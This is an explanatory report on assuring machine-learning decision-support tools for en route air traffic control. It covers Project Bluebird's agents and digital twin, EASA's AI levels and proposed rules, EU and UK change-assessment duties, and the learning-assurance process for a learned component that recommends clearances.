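# Assuring machine-learning decision support in air traffic control

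## Air traffic control and the tools that machine learning offers it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them through shared airspace in good order. Licensed controllers on the ground follow the traffic on radar and give instructions that pilots must obey. Computers have helped with this for decades, mostly by showing where aircraft are and predicting where they will go next. Machine learning adds newer tools, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. Some of these tools forecast traffic, and researchers are training others to choose instructions for pilots.

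Such a tool must be shown to be safe before it is used in an operations room, and engineers call this work assurance. They state what the tool is for, gather evidence that it does the job safely, and present the case to a regulator. Much of the public record on this work comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS (the company that runs en route air traffic control in the UK), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Bluebird deals with en route traffic, meaning aircraft flying between the areas around their departure and destination airports.

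### One flight through a sector

Controllers work in sectors, which are blocks of airspace with fixed boundaries. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, count 32 basic sectors at the London Area Control Centre. Staff there merge sectors when traffic is light, so between 5 and 15 combined groups are usually open. One tactical controller normally runs each group and talks to the pilots. A planning controller often works alongside, looking further ahead and agreeing with the controllers of neighbouring sectors how traffic will arrive and leave.

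A jet with the callsign BAW123 is climbing away from an English airport. Before it arrives, the sector has a coordination for it, which is an agreement with the previous sector on the point, level and estimated time at which it will cross the boundary. A second coordination sets how it must leave. The pilot tunes to the sector's radio frequency and calls in. The controller compares the jet's route with those of other aircraft and sees that another flight, AEU666, will cross its path at a level BAW123 has to climb through. This is a conflict, and the controller has to deal with it while it is still some minutes away.

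The controller directs aircraft by radio using clearances, which are instructions or permissions. A clearance may set a new level, heading or speed, send the aircraft straight to a waypoint, or require it to reach a certain level by a certain place. The pilot reads the clearance back and the controller checks the readback, because a misheard level can create the conflict that the clearance was meant to prevent. Once BAW123 is clear of other traffic and on course to meet its exit coordination, the controller tells the pilot to contact the next sector's frequency, a step called the sector transfer. If the aircraft cannot reach the agreed level in time, the controllers must make a new agreement before the transfer.

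Controllers do all this for every flight in the sector at once, and with incomplete information. Pepper and colleagues list what makes an aircraft's path hard to predict from the ground: its mass, the local wind, the airline's procedures, and what the pilot intends to do and when. Two aircraft of the same type can climb quite differently after receiving the same clearance.

### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

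The separation minimum is the smallest distance that controllers may allow between two aircraft. In UK en route airspace it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either is enough. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft have neither.

Good controllers aim to do more than avoid a loss of separation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes ensured separation, a technique that NATS teaches its trainees from the first months. The trainee tries to arrange the traffic so that the separation minimum will hold even "if no further instructions are issued".

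An invented example shows the difference. Suppose BAW123 is at flight level 260 (flight levels count hundreds of feet, so about 26,000 feet) and its pilot wants to climb to level 340. AEU666 is cruising at level 300 on a track at right angles. Both fly 8 nautical miles a minute and will reach the crossing point in five minutes. They come within 5 nautical miles of each other about 27 seconds before that. By then BAW123 has to be at level 310 or higher, so it must climb 5,000 feet in a little over four and a half minutes, or about 1,100 feet a minute. A typical climb rate might be 2,000 feet a minute, so the controller could clear BAW123 straight to level 340, and usually nothing would go wrong.

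But if the pilot starts the climb a minute late, the jet needs to climb at about 1,400 feet a minute, and a heavy one on a warm day may not manage it. The two aircraft then lose separation unless the controller notices and steps in. A controller who ensures separation clears BAW123 only to level 290, which is 1,000 feet below AEU666, and gives the rest of the climb after the tracks have crossed. This makes the climb less efficient, but the aircraft pass safely even if the radio fails after the first clearance. Carvell and colleagues illustrate another solution, in which the controller turns AEU666 to pass behind BAW123 so that BAW123 can keep climbing.

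A tool that relies on aircraft climbing at typical rates can run for a long time without a loss of separation, so a count of losses would not reveal this risk. NATS instructors who examined one of Bluebird's software agents found that it had maintained separation throughout but had failed to ensure it six times.

### What the tools do

Tools for controllers differ in how much of the job just described they do, and forecasting tools do the least. The European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL runs a control centre at Maastricht for the upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany. A neural network there predicts the route each flight will actually take, up to six hours before it arrives, and staff use the predictions to estimate how full each sector will be. The network was first used in 2018 and covered 10 to 15% of traffic in 2021, according to *Deep-Learning Based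 Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System* (Belkoura, 2021). In the United States, a forecasting tool called SMART began a 90-day evaluation around Washington on 21 September 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). Forecasts of workload are less advanced. Bluebird researchers have a prototype network that estimates how much of a controller's attention each aircraft will need.

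Arrival managers put flights in order for landing. EUROCONTROL's *AMAN* defines them as systems that continuously calculate sequences and times from the landing rate and the spacing the runway requires. Extended versions reach as far as 200 nautical miles from the airport, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, lists Heathrow, Gatwick, Copenhagen, Munich and Vienna among the airports that have them. Canada's national provider uses an arrival manager from Frequentis (2026). Arrival managers do not require machine learning, but learned models are beginning to be used for the same work. EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network* describes COAST, a service that fits models of the spacing between landing aircraft to each airport's weather and flight records.

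The London centre has used iFACTS for conflict detection since November 2011, according to BBC News' *Why air traffic control still needs the human touch*. iFACTS predicts each aircraft's path from its flight plan and latest clearance, checks for conflicts, and warns the controller when an aircraft strays from its clearance. FlightGlobal reported before the launch that the system could project a path up to 18 minutes ahead and let the controller test a clearance on screen before giving it. Aimee, a counterpart for airports that uses machine learning, monitors runways and taxiways through cameras and flags possible conflicts. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reported that it was on trial at Heathrow and at Changi in Singapore in 2025.

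The research partnership has tried two kinds of tool: a "what-if" tool tests a clearance the controller has in mind, and a "what-else" tool shows which other clearances would be free of conflict. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks*, the trials included real-time simulations and a shadow trial, in which a tool runs beside live operations without affecting them. Controllers became more aware of the traffic situation, and the what-else tool proved especially important when traffic was dense.

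ARGOS, under development at Maastricht, would go further by proposing the best solutions to the controller and carrying out some of them itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*. It was evidently still a prototype in July 2026, when EUROCONTROL signed the contract recorded in *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026). Bluebird's agents already issue clearances without going through a controller, but only to simulated aircraft.

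### Does any system in service already decide?

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that "no systems exist that automate the decision-making process for controllers". They added that current tools identify conflicts and predict paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take".

The first statement holds for the most important decision, how to keep two aircraft apart. ARGOS is the nearest candidate for an exception, according to the Bluebird researchers, but it is not in operation. SMART works on schedules and routes before departure, and the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for separation. The only machine that routinely tells pilots to climb or descend is the collision-avoidance system in the cockpit, which is a last resort for when air traffic control has already failed.

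The second statement is too strong, because extended arrival managers do suggest actions. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Collaborative platform enhances extended arrival manager* explains that controllers in sectors far from the airport receive advisories, which they can use to tell pilots to change speed before the descent begins. The advisories concern the landing queue, and the controller still has to check that the new speed creates no conflict. Controllers at several large centres therefore already work with machine recommendations. They lack recommendations on how to resolve a conflict, which is a narrower gap than the Bluebird paper implies.

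### Learned components and written rules

iFACTS shows what written rules look like. A conflict detector of this type follows statements such as "warn if two predicted paths come closer than a set distance while their levels are less than 1,000 feet apart". An engineer can read each statement, trace it to a requirement and test it at its limits. The makers of iFACTS went further and used formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its specification demands; Chapman, in *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, describes the work.

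The Maastricht route predictor was built differently. Its developers gave a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, the flight plans of past flights and the schedule of military airspace closures. They compared the network's output with the routes the aircraft had flown, and a training algorithm adjusted the numbers step by step to reduce the difference. Nobody wrote a rule that flights from a certain direction cut a certain corner when a military area is open. If that habit is in the data, the network can reproduce it, but engineers can't find it in any single line of code because it is spread across all those numbers.

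Engineers can therefore no longer determine what the component will do by reading its code, and its behaviour may change when conditions stop resembling the training data. As precautions, Belkoura's team described routes by coordinates rather than waypoint names, so that renaming a waypoint would not disrupt the predictor, and built the network on top of existing hand-written logic. Training improved the accuracy of the predicted routes, which the developers measured, but it did not always produce a more correct list of the sectors a flight would enter, which the staff needed for their counts. A predicted path can be closer to the true one overall and still cross the corner of a sector that the aircraft never enters.

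Some machine-learning components are trained without examples of correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions in a simulation, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher numerical reward. Training can take many thousands of hours of simulated traffic.

An AI agent in this field is any software that chooses instructions for aircraft, whether or not it uses machine learning. Bluebird has built five mature agents, some of which use reinforcement learning. The two that instructors examined in 2025 do not. One follows a decision tree drawn from interviews with experts, and the other searches for good routes with an optimisation algorithm. ARGOS, the system closest to issuing real clearances, uses hand-written heuristics. The learned components now in service make predictions, so a learned component with authority over clearances would have no precedent among these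 tools. It is also the hardest case to assure.

### Digital twins and training simulators

Neither an agent nor a trainee controller can practise on real aircraft, so trainees learn on simulators. The simulator at NATS's college presents an imaginary sector called Medway, with about 30 practice exercises in which instructors have placed conflicts by hand. A colleague known as a pseudo-pilot plays the pilots and answers the trainee by voice.

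A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular real system. It takes in data from that system and can predict its behaviour. Bluebird's twin copies the airspace of the London centre. It uses radar tracks, flight plans, clearances and weather data, with records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and a live feed for current traffic. A researcher can replay the traffic from a past afternoon and have an agent control a single sector, while the aircraft outside it fly exactly as they did that day. Inside the sector, the aircraft respond to the agent's clearances, but their responses vary between runs because the twin samples each climb and descent from the range seen in past flights.

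Pepper and colleagues grant that existing simulators do some of this, but they argue for a new system because none combines realistic variation between aircraft with operational data and connections for both software agents and human examiners. The twin also runs up to 200 times faster than real time in the simplest scenarios, which makes reinforcement learning practical. It can load the college's Medway exercises, in which case it does much the same work as the college simulator. The model that generates the twin's climbs and descents is itself learned, so the twin needs assurance before anyone relies on what an agent does inside it.

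### Why automate, and who objects

Traffic growth is the most common reason given for more automation. Pepper and colleagues argue that rising demand, together with drones and electric air taxis, calls for "a step change in automation" because gradual improvements are unlikely to be enough. Recent European growth is more modest. EUROCONTROL expected an average of 2% more traffic in summer 2026 than a year before, and 5.1% more in the busiest weeks (ATC Network, *EUROCONTROL's #thinkNetwork 2026 guide for operational aviation staff now available*, 2026). Maastricht handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, also 2% more than the year before (EUROCONTROL, 2026). At that rate, traffic grows by a fifth in a little over nine years. This growth creates real pressure, especially in peak weeks, but it does not by itself show that improving today's tools would be insufficient.

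Staffing is a stronger reason to use these tools. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) attributes 79% of the delay that European flow managers imposed on en route traffic in the week of 9 to 15 March 2026 to shortages of control capacity or staff. The total delay that week was small, about 0.3 minutes a flight, and the category combines staffing with other limits on capacity, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much delay a given tool would remove. New controllers take a long time to train. The basic course at NATS lasts five months and is only the first stage. Maastricht plans to recruit more than 100 students over the coming years, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC reports strong performance in 2025* (2026).

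Fuel prices rose 87% in two weeks in March 2026, and aircraft burn less fuel when they slow down early and avoid circling near the airport. Arrival managers already save some of this fuel while leaving the controller in charge, so saving fuel is at least as good a reason to use advisory tools as to use agents that act alone.

Controllers' organisations object less to new technology than to the idea that it should replace them. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) calls the removal of human operators "simply not feasible" in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024). Its argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution becomes. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle unexpected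 situations, but the skills they need for this fade from lack of practice. The federation adds that machine learning will bring new uncertainties, and it wants controllers to take part in the design from the start. It has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but that doesn't affect whether its point about fading skills is correct.

NATS says Bluebird's agents may in future "help and potentially advise" controllers, which sounds close to what the federation is asking for. But leaving the decision with a person does not fully answer the objection. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor who is not against automation, told Scientific American, "If you start depending on automation, you lower your guard." That can happen even to a controller who only receives advice, and it is most likely when the advice is nearly always right.

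## Defining the tool's job and finding the rules that apply

Controllers can judge how far to rely on a tool only if its makers have said clearly what it is for. Assurance therefore begins with a written description of the tool's job. In a September 2026 paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) advised regulators in Asia and the Pacific to obtain this description before discussing detailed routes to approval. The agency's suggested questions cover the tool's task, the decisions it may influence, the limits of its operating domain and what it should not be used for.

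### A tool that recommends clearances

A hypothetical advisory tool supports a single en route sector between flight levels 250 and 350, with one tactical and one planning controller. A learned component picks a clearance, and the tool shows it to the tactical controller, who either gives it to the pilot by radio or ignores it.

The tool's task needs to be stated specifically enough to test, and "helps controllers resolve conflicts" is too vague. A usable statement might be that whenever the trajectory predictor (the model that computes where each aircraft will be) shows two aircraft coming within 7 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other in the next ten minutes, the tool proposes one clearance within five seconds. The clearance must ensure separation from all known traffic and let the aircraft meet its exit coordination. If the tool finds no such clearance, it displays that fact. An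 engineer can turn each part into a test. The last part is easy to leave out, but without it the tool will propose a bad clearance whenever no good option exists.

The list of inputs needs the same care. Suppose the controller tells BAW123 by radio to stop its climb at level 290 but forgets to enter this in the system. The tool still predicts a climb to level 340 and may propose turning another aircraft to avoid a climb that will not happen. The description therefore has to state that the tool depends on entered clearances, so that the assessment covers what happens when one is missing.

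The job grows considerably if the tool may issue clearances itself.

| Part of the job | The tool recommends | The tool issues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose one clearance for each predicted conflict | Also choose the moment, send the clearance, check the readback and correct errors |
| Users | Tactical controllers qualified on the sector and trained on the tool | The same controllers as supervisors, and the pilots who receive its instructions |
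| Authority | None; only the controller gives clearances | Levels and headings for aircraft that the controller has assigned to it; no changes to coordinations |
| Inputs | Radar tracks, flight plans, entered clearances, coordinations, wind forecasts, airspace closures | Also readbacks and pilots' requests |
| Response when conditions exceed its limits | Withdraw the proposal and tell the controller | Leave its aircraft in ensured separation and hand them back |
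| Forbidden uses | Emergencies, merged sectors, training new controllers, justifying fewer staff | Also any period without a supervising controller |

The two versions can have the same model and screen, so the description has to specify what happens when the controller does nothing. For example, many aircraft can receive clearances as text over a data link. If the controller has to press a button to send the text the tool proposes, the controller decides. But if the tool sends it after 20 seconds unless the controller cancels, the tool decides and the controller supervises.

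Prohibitions on certain uses matter most once a tool has performed well. A manager who sees controllers coping easily may want to merge two sectors and have one controller run both with the tool's help, even though all the evidence came from one sector with its normal staff. Bollero (2026) reported in *EEUU aplica IA a la gestión del tráfico aéreo* that the US aviation regulator has set a limit of this kind for its forecasting tool SMART, stressing that it can't be used to replace controllers.

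### The operational design domain

The description of a learned component also needs to state its operational design domain, the conditions under which its makers intend it to work. EASA pairs this with an operational domain for the whole system. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of EASA's latest guidance, the agency treats the pair as a "proxy" for traceability. Because engineers can't trace a recommendation to a written rule, they can instead show that it arose under conditions they had declared and tested.

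For the example tool, the domain might allow at most 14 aircraft on the frequency, a listed set of aircraft types, winds of up to 120 knots, radar data no more than 12 seconds old and the sector in its standard shape. It might exclude thunderstorms that force pilots off their routes. The tool needs a way to measure each condition and a response for when a condition isn't met. Some conditions are hard to measure. For example, no sensor detects that a controller has forgotten to enter a clearance, so the tool can only infer it when the aircraft stops following the path in the system.

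Declaring a separate range for each condition can also overstate what the data support. Suppose the busiest traffic, the strongest winds, an active military area and poor radar coverage each occur in a tenth of all quarter-hours. If they are unrelated, all four coincide in one quarter-hour in 10,000. A sector open 16 hours a day has about 23,000 quarter-hours a year, so this happens about twice a year. Each value lies inside its declared range, but the training data contain almost no examples of the combination. The developers can exclude such combinations or simulate them, but if they simulate them, the argument also depends on the quality of the simulator.

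The limits also have to suit the work. If the tool stops at 15 aircraft and the sector regularly reaches 16, controllers lose their help at the busiest moment, after getting used to it in the quieter minutes before. The makers could test the tool beyond the heaviest traffic that the sector accepts, or have it warn the controller well before the limit. A tool that issues clearances must give this warning, because it can't just stop while it is directing six aircraft through a crossing. An advisory tool can go blank and leave the controller no worse off than before it was installed, at least while the controller's own skills are fresh.

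### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI in aviation into four levels, according to how much the system decides. A Level 0 system gathers or analyses information without dealing directly with a user or having any link to a decision. The example tool would be at Level 0 if the provider ran it overnight on recorded traffic to count conflicts.

Level 1 covers assistance to a person who makes every decision. Both mefby and 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site about drone rules, split this level in two. At Level 1A, the system adds to what the person perceives, for instance by highlighting a predicted conflict. At Level 1B, it helps the person choose. The example tool is Level 1B because it recommends a clearance.

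The tool moves to Level 2 when it sends clearances itself while a controller oversees it and can override it at any moment, as in the version with the 20-second countdown. Level 2 is subdivided by how the work is shared. At Level 3 the tool would have full authority. In mefby's account, Level 3A has a human at a distance who steps in when the system raises an alert, such as a controller on call while the sector runs by itself at night, and Level 3B has no human involved.

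These levels record who decides, not how much harm an error could do. A background tool at Level 0 has little effect on safety almost by definition, but a Level 1B tool whose advice controllers accept 99 times in 100 may cause nearly as many wrong clearances as a Level 2 tool with the same model. For air traffic systems, EASA deals with severity separately through a software assurance level, which rises with the damage a failure could cause and determines how much evidence the developer must produce. EASA also wants the effort to match "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". Developers should therefore estimate reliance from how controllers use the tool, rather than assume it is low because the tool is labelled "advisory".

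### The duty to assess every change

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 already sets the main obligation for an air traffic provider in the EU, even without AI-specific rules. The provider must assess any change to its functional system, whatever the technology. The regulation defines this system as procedures, people and equipment working together. Installing the example tool changes all three, because it adds equipment, controllers will scan the traffic differently, and they will need a procedure for rejecting a proposal.

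The provider first notifies its competent authority, usually the national regulator, and informs other organisations affected by the change. These might include a neighbouring centre that would receive aircraft on different headings. The provider then sets the scope of its safety assessment, which has to cover the transition into service, the planned ways of working when something fails, and how the new parts interact with everything that stays the same.

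The provider identifies hazards within that scope. For the example tool, these would include a proposal that creates a second conflict, a proposal that arrives too late, and a controller who stops checking proposals. The provider sets safety criteria, analyses the risk of each hazard, reduces the risks that fail the criteria, and verifies the result. It must also specify what it will monitor afterwards to show that the criteria are still met. The criteria may be numerical levels of risk or other measures that relate to risk. The second option is useful here because losses of separation are rare. Instead of waiting for them, a provider could count how often controllers failed to ensure separation with and without the tool.

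The provider produces a documented argument that the criteria are valid and that the changed system will satisfy them and continue to do so. The authority decides whether to review this argument. It must do so if the argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider and the possible consequences are severe enough to make that combination significant. A learned component that proposes how to keep aircraft apart would very probably require review. Once the authority decides to review a change, the provider cannot put it into service without approval.

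Equipment makers also have duties. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 requires an EASA certificate for ground equipment that supports controllers in separating aircraft. The certificate covers the design, but the provider still has to assess what happens when its staff use the product in its sector.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a task to simplify the assessment rules now that equipment has its own conformity rules. EASA has dropped a 2019 proposal and plans a new consultation in 2027 and a decision in 2028. A provider that starts a long project now may finish it under revised rules.

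### What EASA has proposed for AI

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. The specifications are meant to apply across aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists their subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems at Levels 1 and 2 that use supervised or unsupervised learning. A supervised model trains on examples with known answers, as the Maastricht route predictor did, while an unsupervised model looks for patterns in data without such answers.

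According to 120magl, an organisation would have to set up a process for meeting the specifications and document how its system complies. It would classify each hazard on a five-step severity scale, from fatalities to no impact, and estimate its likelihood per hour of operation. "Extremely improbable", the lowest likelihood, means less than once in a billion hours. Severity and likelihood together determine an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. Another article covers design around the human user, which 120magl takes to mean that an assistant that suggests how to resolve a conflict would have to explain its suggestion clearly and let the controller override it instantly.

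The same summary reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It is not obvious whether this excludes the example tool. A bad clearance could at worst lead to a mid-air collision, but the controller who checks the tool's suggestion, the conflict alert on the ground and the collision-avoidance system in the cockpit could each prevent it. A developer could argue that the advisory version cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. That argument is harder to make once the tool issues clearances, because the controller then checks the clearance only after it has gone out, if at all.

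Comments on EASA's proposed specifications closed on 10 March 2026, according to its consultation register, and EASA plans to adopt the specifications in 2027. They will have little direct effect on air traffic providers until a second proposal adds them to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations EASA intends to amend, including Regulation 2017/373 and the regulation on controllers' licences.

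EASA planned to consult on this second proposal in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of 10 September, the consultation was still to come and EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal. There was still no sign of the consultation by early December. EASA plans to issue its opinion in 2027 and expects the Commission to adopt the rules that same year, but this schedule now looks tight.

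### The concept papers

In the meantime, EASA's most detailed advice is in its non-binding concept papers. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It added the Level 2 guidance and expanded EASA's earlier work on learning assurance, the evidence that a model was trained and checked properly. One of its worked examples is a learned model of climb and descent rates for trajectory prediction, which is close to what the example tool would need as an input. EASA says applicants may use the guidance to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

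Proposed Issue 3 came out on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes three additions: reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason over an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3. According to Mefby's summary, Level 3 allows a person to oversee the system remotely and act when it raises an alert, or the applicant to build an independent oversight system to replace that person. It is not clear that the second arrangement would satisfy controllers or the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

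Mefby also reports a change in how EASA would credit safety benefits. Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the draft, an applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level lowered by one step, except for the most catastrophic failures, and never below a set minimum. This would suit an advisory tool that catches conflicts controllers miss. It would also give developers an incentive to be optimistic when estimating a benefit that is hard to measure before the tool is in service, so much would depend on the EASA board that judges these claims.

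### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The maker of a hiring tool must meet these requirements directly, whereas air traffic providers and their suppliers follow aviation rules that take them into account. Article 108 creates this arrangement by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation, so that the Commission must consider the Section 2 requirements when it makes aviation rules for AI systems that serve as safety components. This is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Section 2.

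The Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment to the Act in June 2026, according to *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026), and the amendment has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, and the later one is for AI in regulated products.

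Neither date is a direct deadline for the example tool, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic but not in air traffic. The Act applies to aviation through Article 108 instead. The relevant date for a provider is when the amended aviation rules take effect, which has not yet been set.

### Britain and the United States

Bluebird's agents would come before the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The UK kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law after leaving the EU, so NATS has much the same duty to assess changes, but the AI Act does not govern its work in British airspace. The CAA has published principles for AI and autonomy (CAP2970) and a strategy (CAP3064). These indicate its priorities, such as transparency and accountability, but lack the technical detail of EASA's papers.

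The UK CAA has drawn on others' work where it needed detail. For example, it consulted on a special condition for machine learning in aircraft (an extra requirement for a case that existing rules do not cover). It relied on EASA's framework and explained that the current specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for the purpose. A British developer of a ground tool can reasonably expect EASA's guidance to be good preparation for the CAA's questions, though the CAA has not promised this.

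The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It favours an incremental approach and the use of industry standards, and has no equivalent of EASA's levels. It sharply distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. The example tool would be learned AI. The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control, so a developer there has to satisfy it as customer and regulator. The American and European approaches may yet converge, since the FAA was in the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

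### The missing industry standard

Regulators usually leave detailed methods to industry standards and accept compliance with them as evidence. For machine learning, the standard is meant to be ED-324, also numbered ARP6983 because EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing it together. EASA said in Issue 2 that it would draw partly on this work to complete its own guidance.

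ED-324 was probably still unfinished in late 2026. Corry (2026), in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, reported on a meeting of 12 and 13 November at which EASA, EUROCAE and the manufacturer Thales discussed certification. The report groups ED-324 with "emerging standards". An applicant can follow the drafts but cannot yet simply cite an accepted method, so it has to justify each choice to the regulator, which takes longer and produces less predictable results.

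### Techniques without rules, and what an applicant can do

NPA 2025-07 leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, generative systems and Level 3 for a later extension. Reinforcement learning is the most important of these gaps for air traffic control, because researchers use it to train agents that choose clearances. Proposed Issue 3 discusses reinforcement learning and Level 3, but only as draft guidance.

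Learning during operation is a harder case, and 120magl lists it among the proposal's exclusions. Even without that exclusion, it would fit badly with the duty to assess changes, because a component that adjusts itself every night is no longer the one the provider's argument covered. It is more practical to freeze the model, collect new data while it works, and notify and assess each retrained version as a change. A frozen model loses some performance when traffic patterns shift, but the provider always knows which version its evidence describes.

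The regulatory position is easier for software with hand-written rules. EASA distinguishes such software from symbolic AI when engineers can trace every rule, as mefby explains, so a hand-written decision tree like that of one Bluebird agent would probably count as conventional software. EASA noted in Issue 2 that some applicants were already moving towards knowledge-based methods because of high safety standards. Software with hand-written rules still needs the full change assessment, since those rules can also send an aircraft the wrong way.

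A developer who needs a learned component can make the assurance case easier by starting at Level 1 and passing every proposal through a conventional conflict check before the controller sees it. The check removes clearances that lead to a predicted loss of separation. It doesn't help if the check and the learned component rely on the same trajectory predictor and that predictor is wrong, so the two should be as independent as the design allows. EASA applies related reasoning to the tools organisations use in safety work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but otherwise the organisation should qualify it in proportion to the risk. This principle could well apply to a simulator that supplies test evidence for the example tool.

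The applicant can also approach the regulator early. EASA recommends non-binding technical exchanges to avoid "late surprises", and its AI roadmap reports that certification projects already apply the concept papers through special conditions. That route comes from certification, so for a change in a control centre, the provider would have to agree an equivalent with its own authority.

A reinforcement-learning agent would still fall outside the proposed rules. Freezing the agent after training deals with the objection to learning in service, but the scope of NPA 2025-07 also depends on how the agent was trained. Developers could use the agent to discover good strategies and then write those strategies out as rules, though the rules would perform somewhat worse than the agent. If they keep the agent, they will have to build much of its safety argument without an adopted standard to follow.

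## Building the safety argument for a learned component

The established safety argument for ordinary aviation software starts with hazards. For a conflict detector, one hazard is that two aircraft converge and no warning appears. Analysts give the hazard a severity class, which determines how often it may occur and how strict the software's assurance level must be. Engineers then write requirements to prevent the hazard, for instance that the detector must warn within five seconds when two predicted paths come too close.

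Programmers turn each requirement into code, and testers write tests for it. At the stricter levels, every requirement must lead to code and to a passed test, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement, which exposes code that nobody asked for. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests run, because an untested branch may hide an error. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain for aircraft, from hazard analysis down to a separate software standard. Ground systems have a similar software standard.

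None of this produces a failure rate for the software. Hardware breaks at random, so engineers can estimate its probability of failure, but a programming error is either there or not. EASA explains that regulators instead accept a disciplined process as grounds for confidence that few errors remain. Designers then arrange the system so that a remaining error is unlikely to cause the hazard by itself.

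### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the learned component of the example clearance tool is a neural network, trained on past conflicts and the clearances that controllers gave to resolve them. The top requirement is still to propose a clearance that ensures separation, but engineers can't break it down into requirements for the individual numbers in the network. Code coverage also loses its meaning, because the program that runs a network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single test can run nearly all of it.

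A learned component's training data contain much of what a programmer would have written as requirements. If the records include hardly any conflicts in strong westerly winds, the effect resembles a missing requirement, but a reviewer will not find a gap in any document. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) reports that existing standards lack methods for verifying datasets. It also points out that safety does not depend on the component alone. A proposal that arrives four seconds late is harmless in a quiet sector but may be dangerous when the controller is already behind.

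EASA therefore asks for a cautious estimate of how often the learned component fails in each way that matters, which ordinary software never needed. It separates two sources of error. The first is lack of knowledge, as with the westerly winds, and more data can reduce it. The second is randomness in the data. Two pilots will start the same climb at different moments no matter how many climbs the network has seen, so the tool needs margins to absorb the difference.

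In Issue 2 of its concept paper, the agency also said it would at first accept no learned component at the two strictest software assurance levels for air traffic systems. If the hazard analysis puts the clearance tool at either level, its makers have to redesign the system so that conventional software performs the most critical function.

### The W-shaped process

EASA replaces the broken part of the chain with learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of increasingly large parts. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean extended this to a W. Its first half ends with a check of the trained model, and its second half ends with a check of the model as installed.

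The developers first write requirements for the component and its data, covering where the data come from, how accurate they are and who labelled them. Labels are a problem for the clearance tool because a recorded clearance is not always a good one. Some clearances worked only because the pilot climbed quickly, and a network that copies them learns to rely on quick climbs. Someone therefore has to find these clearances and correct or remove them.

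Data management comes next. The developers collect and clean the records, then divide them into a training set, a validation set for choosing between candidate models, and a held-back test set. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the other two. This rule is not enough for radar data. Bluebird's digital twin receives radar positions every six seconds (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*), so two successive snapshots of a conflict are almost identical but count as different data points. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can score well on the test by memorising the training snapshot. Splitting the records by whole weeks largely avoids this.

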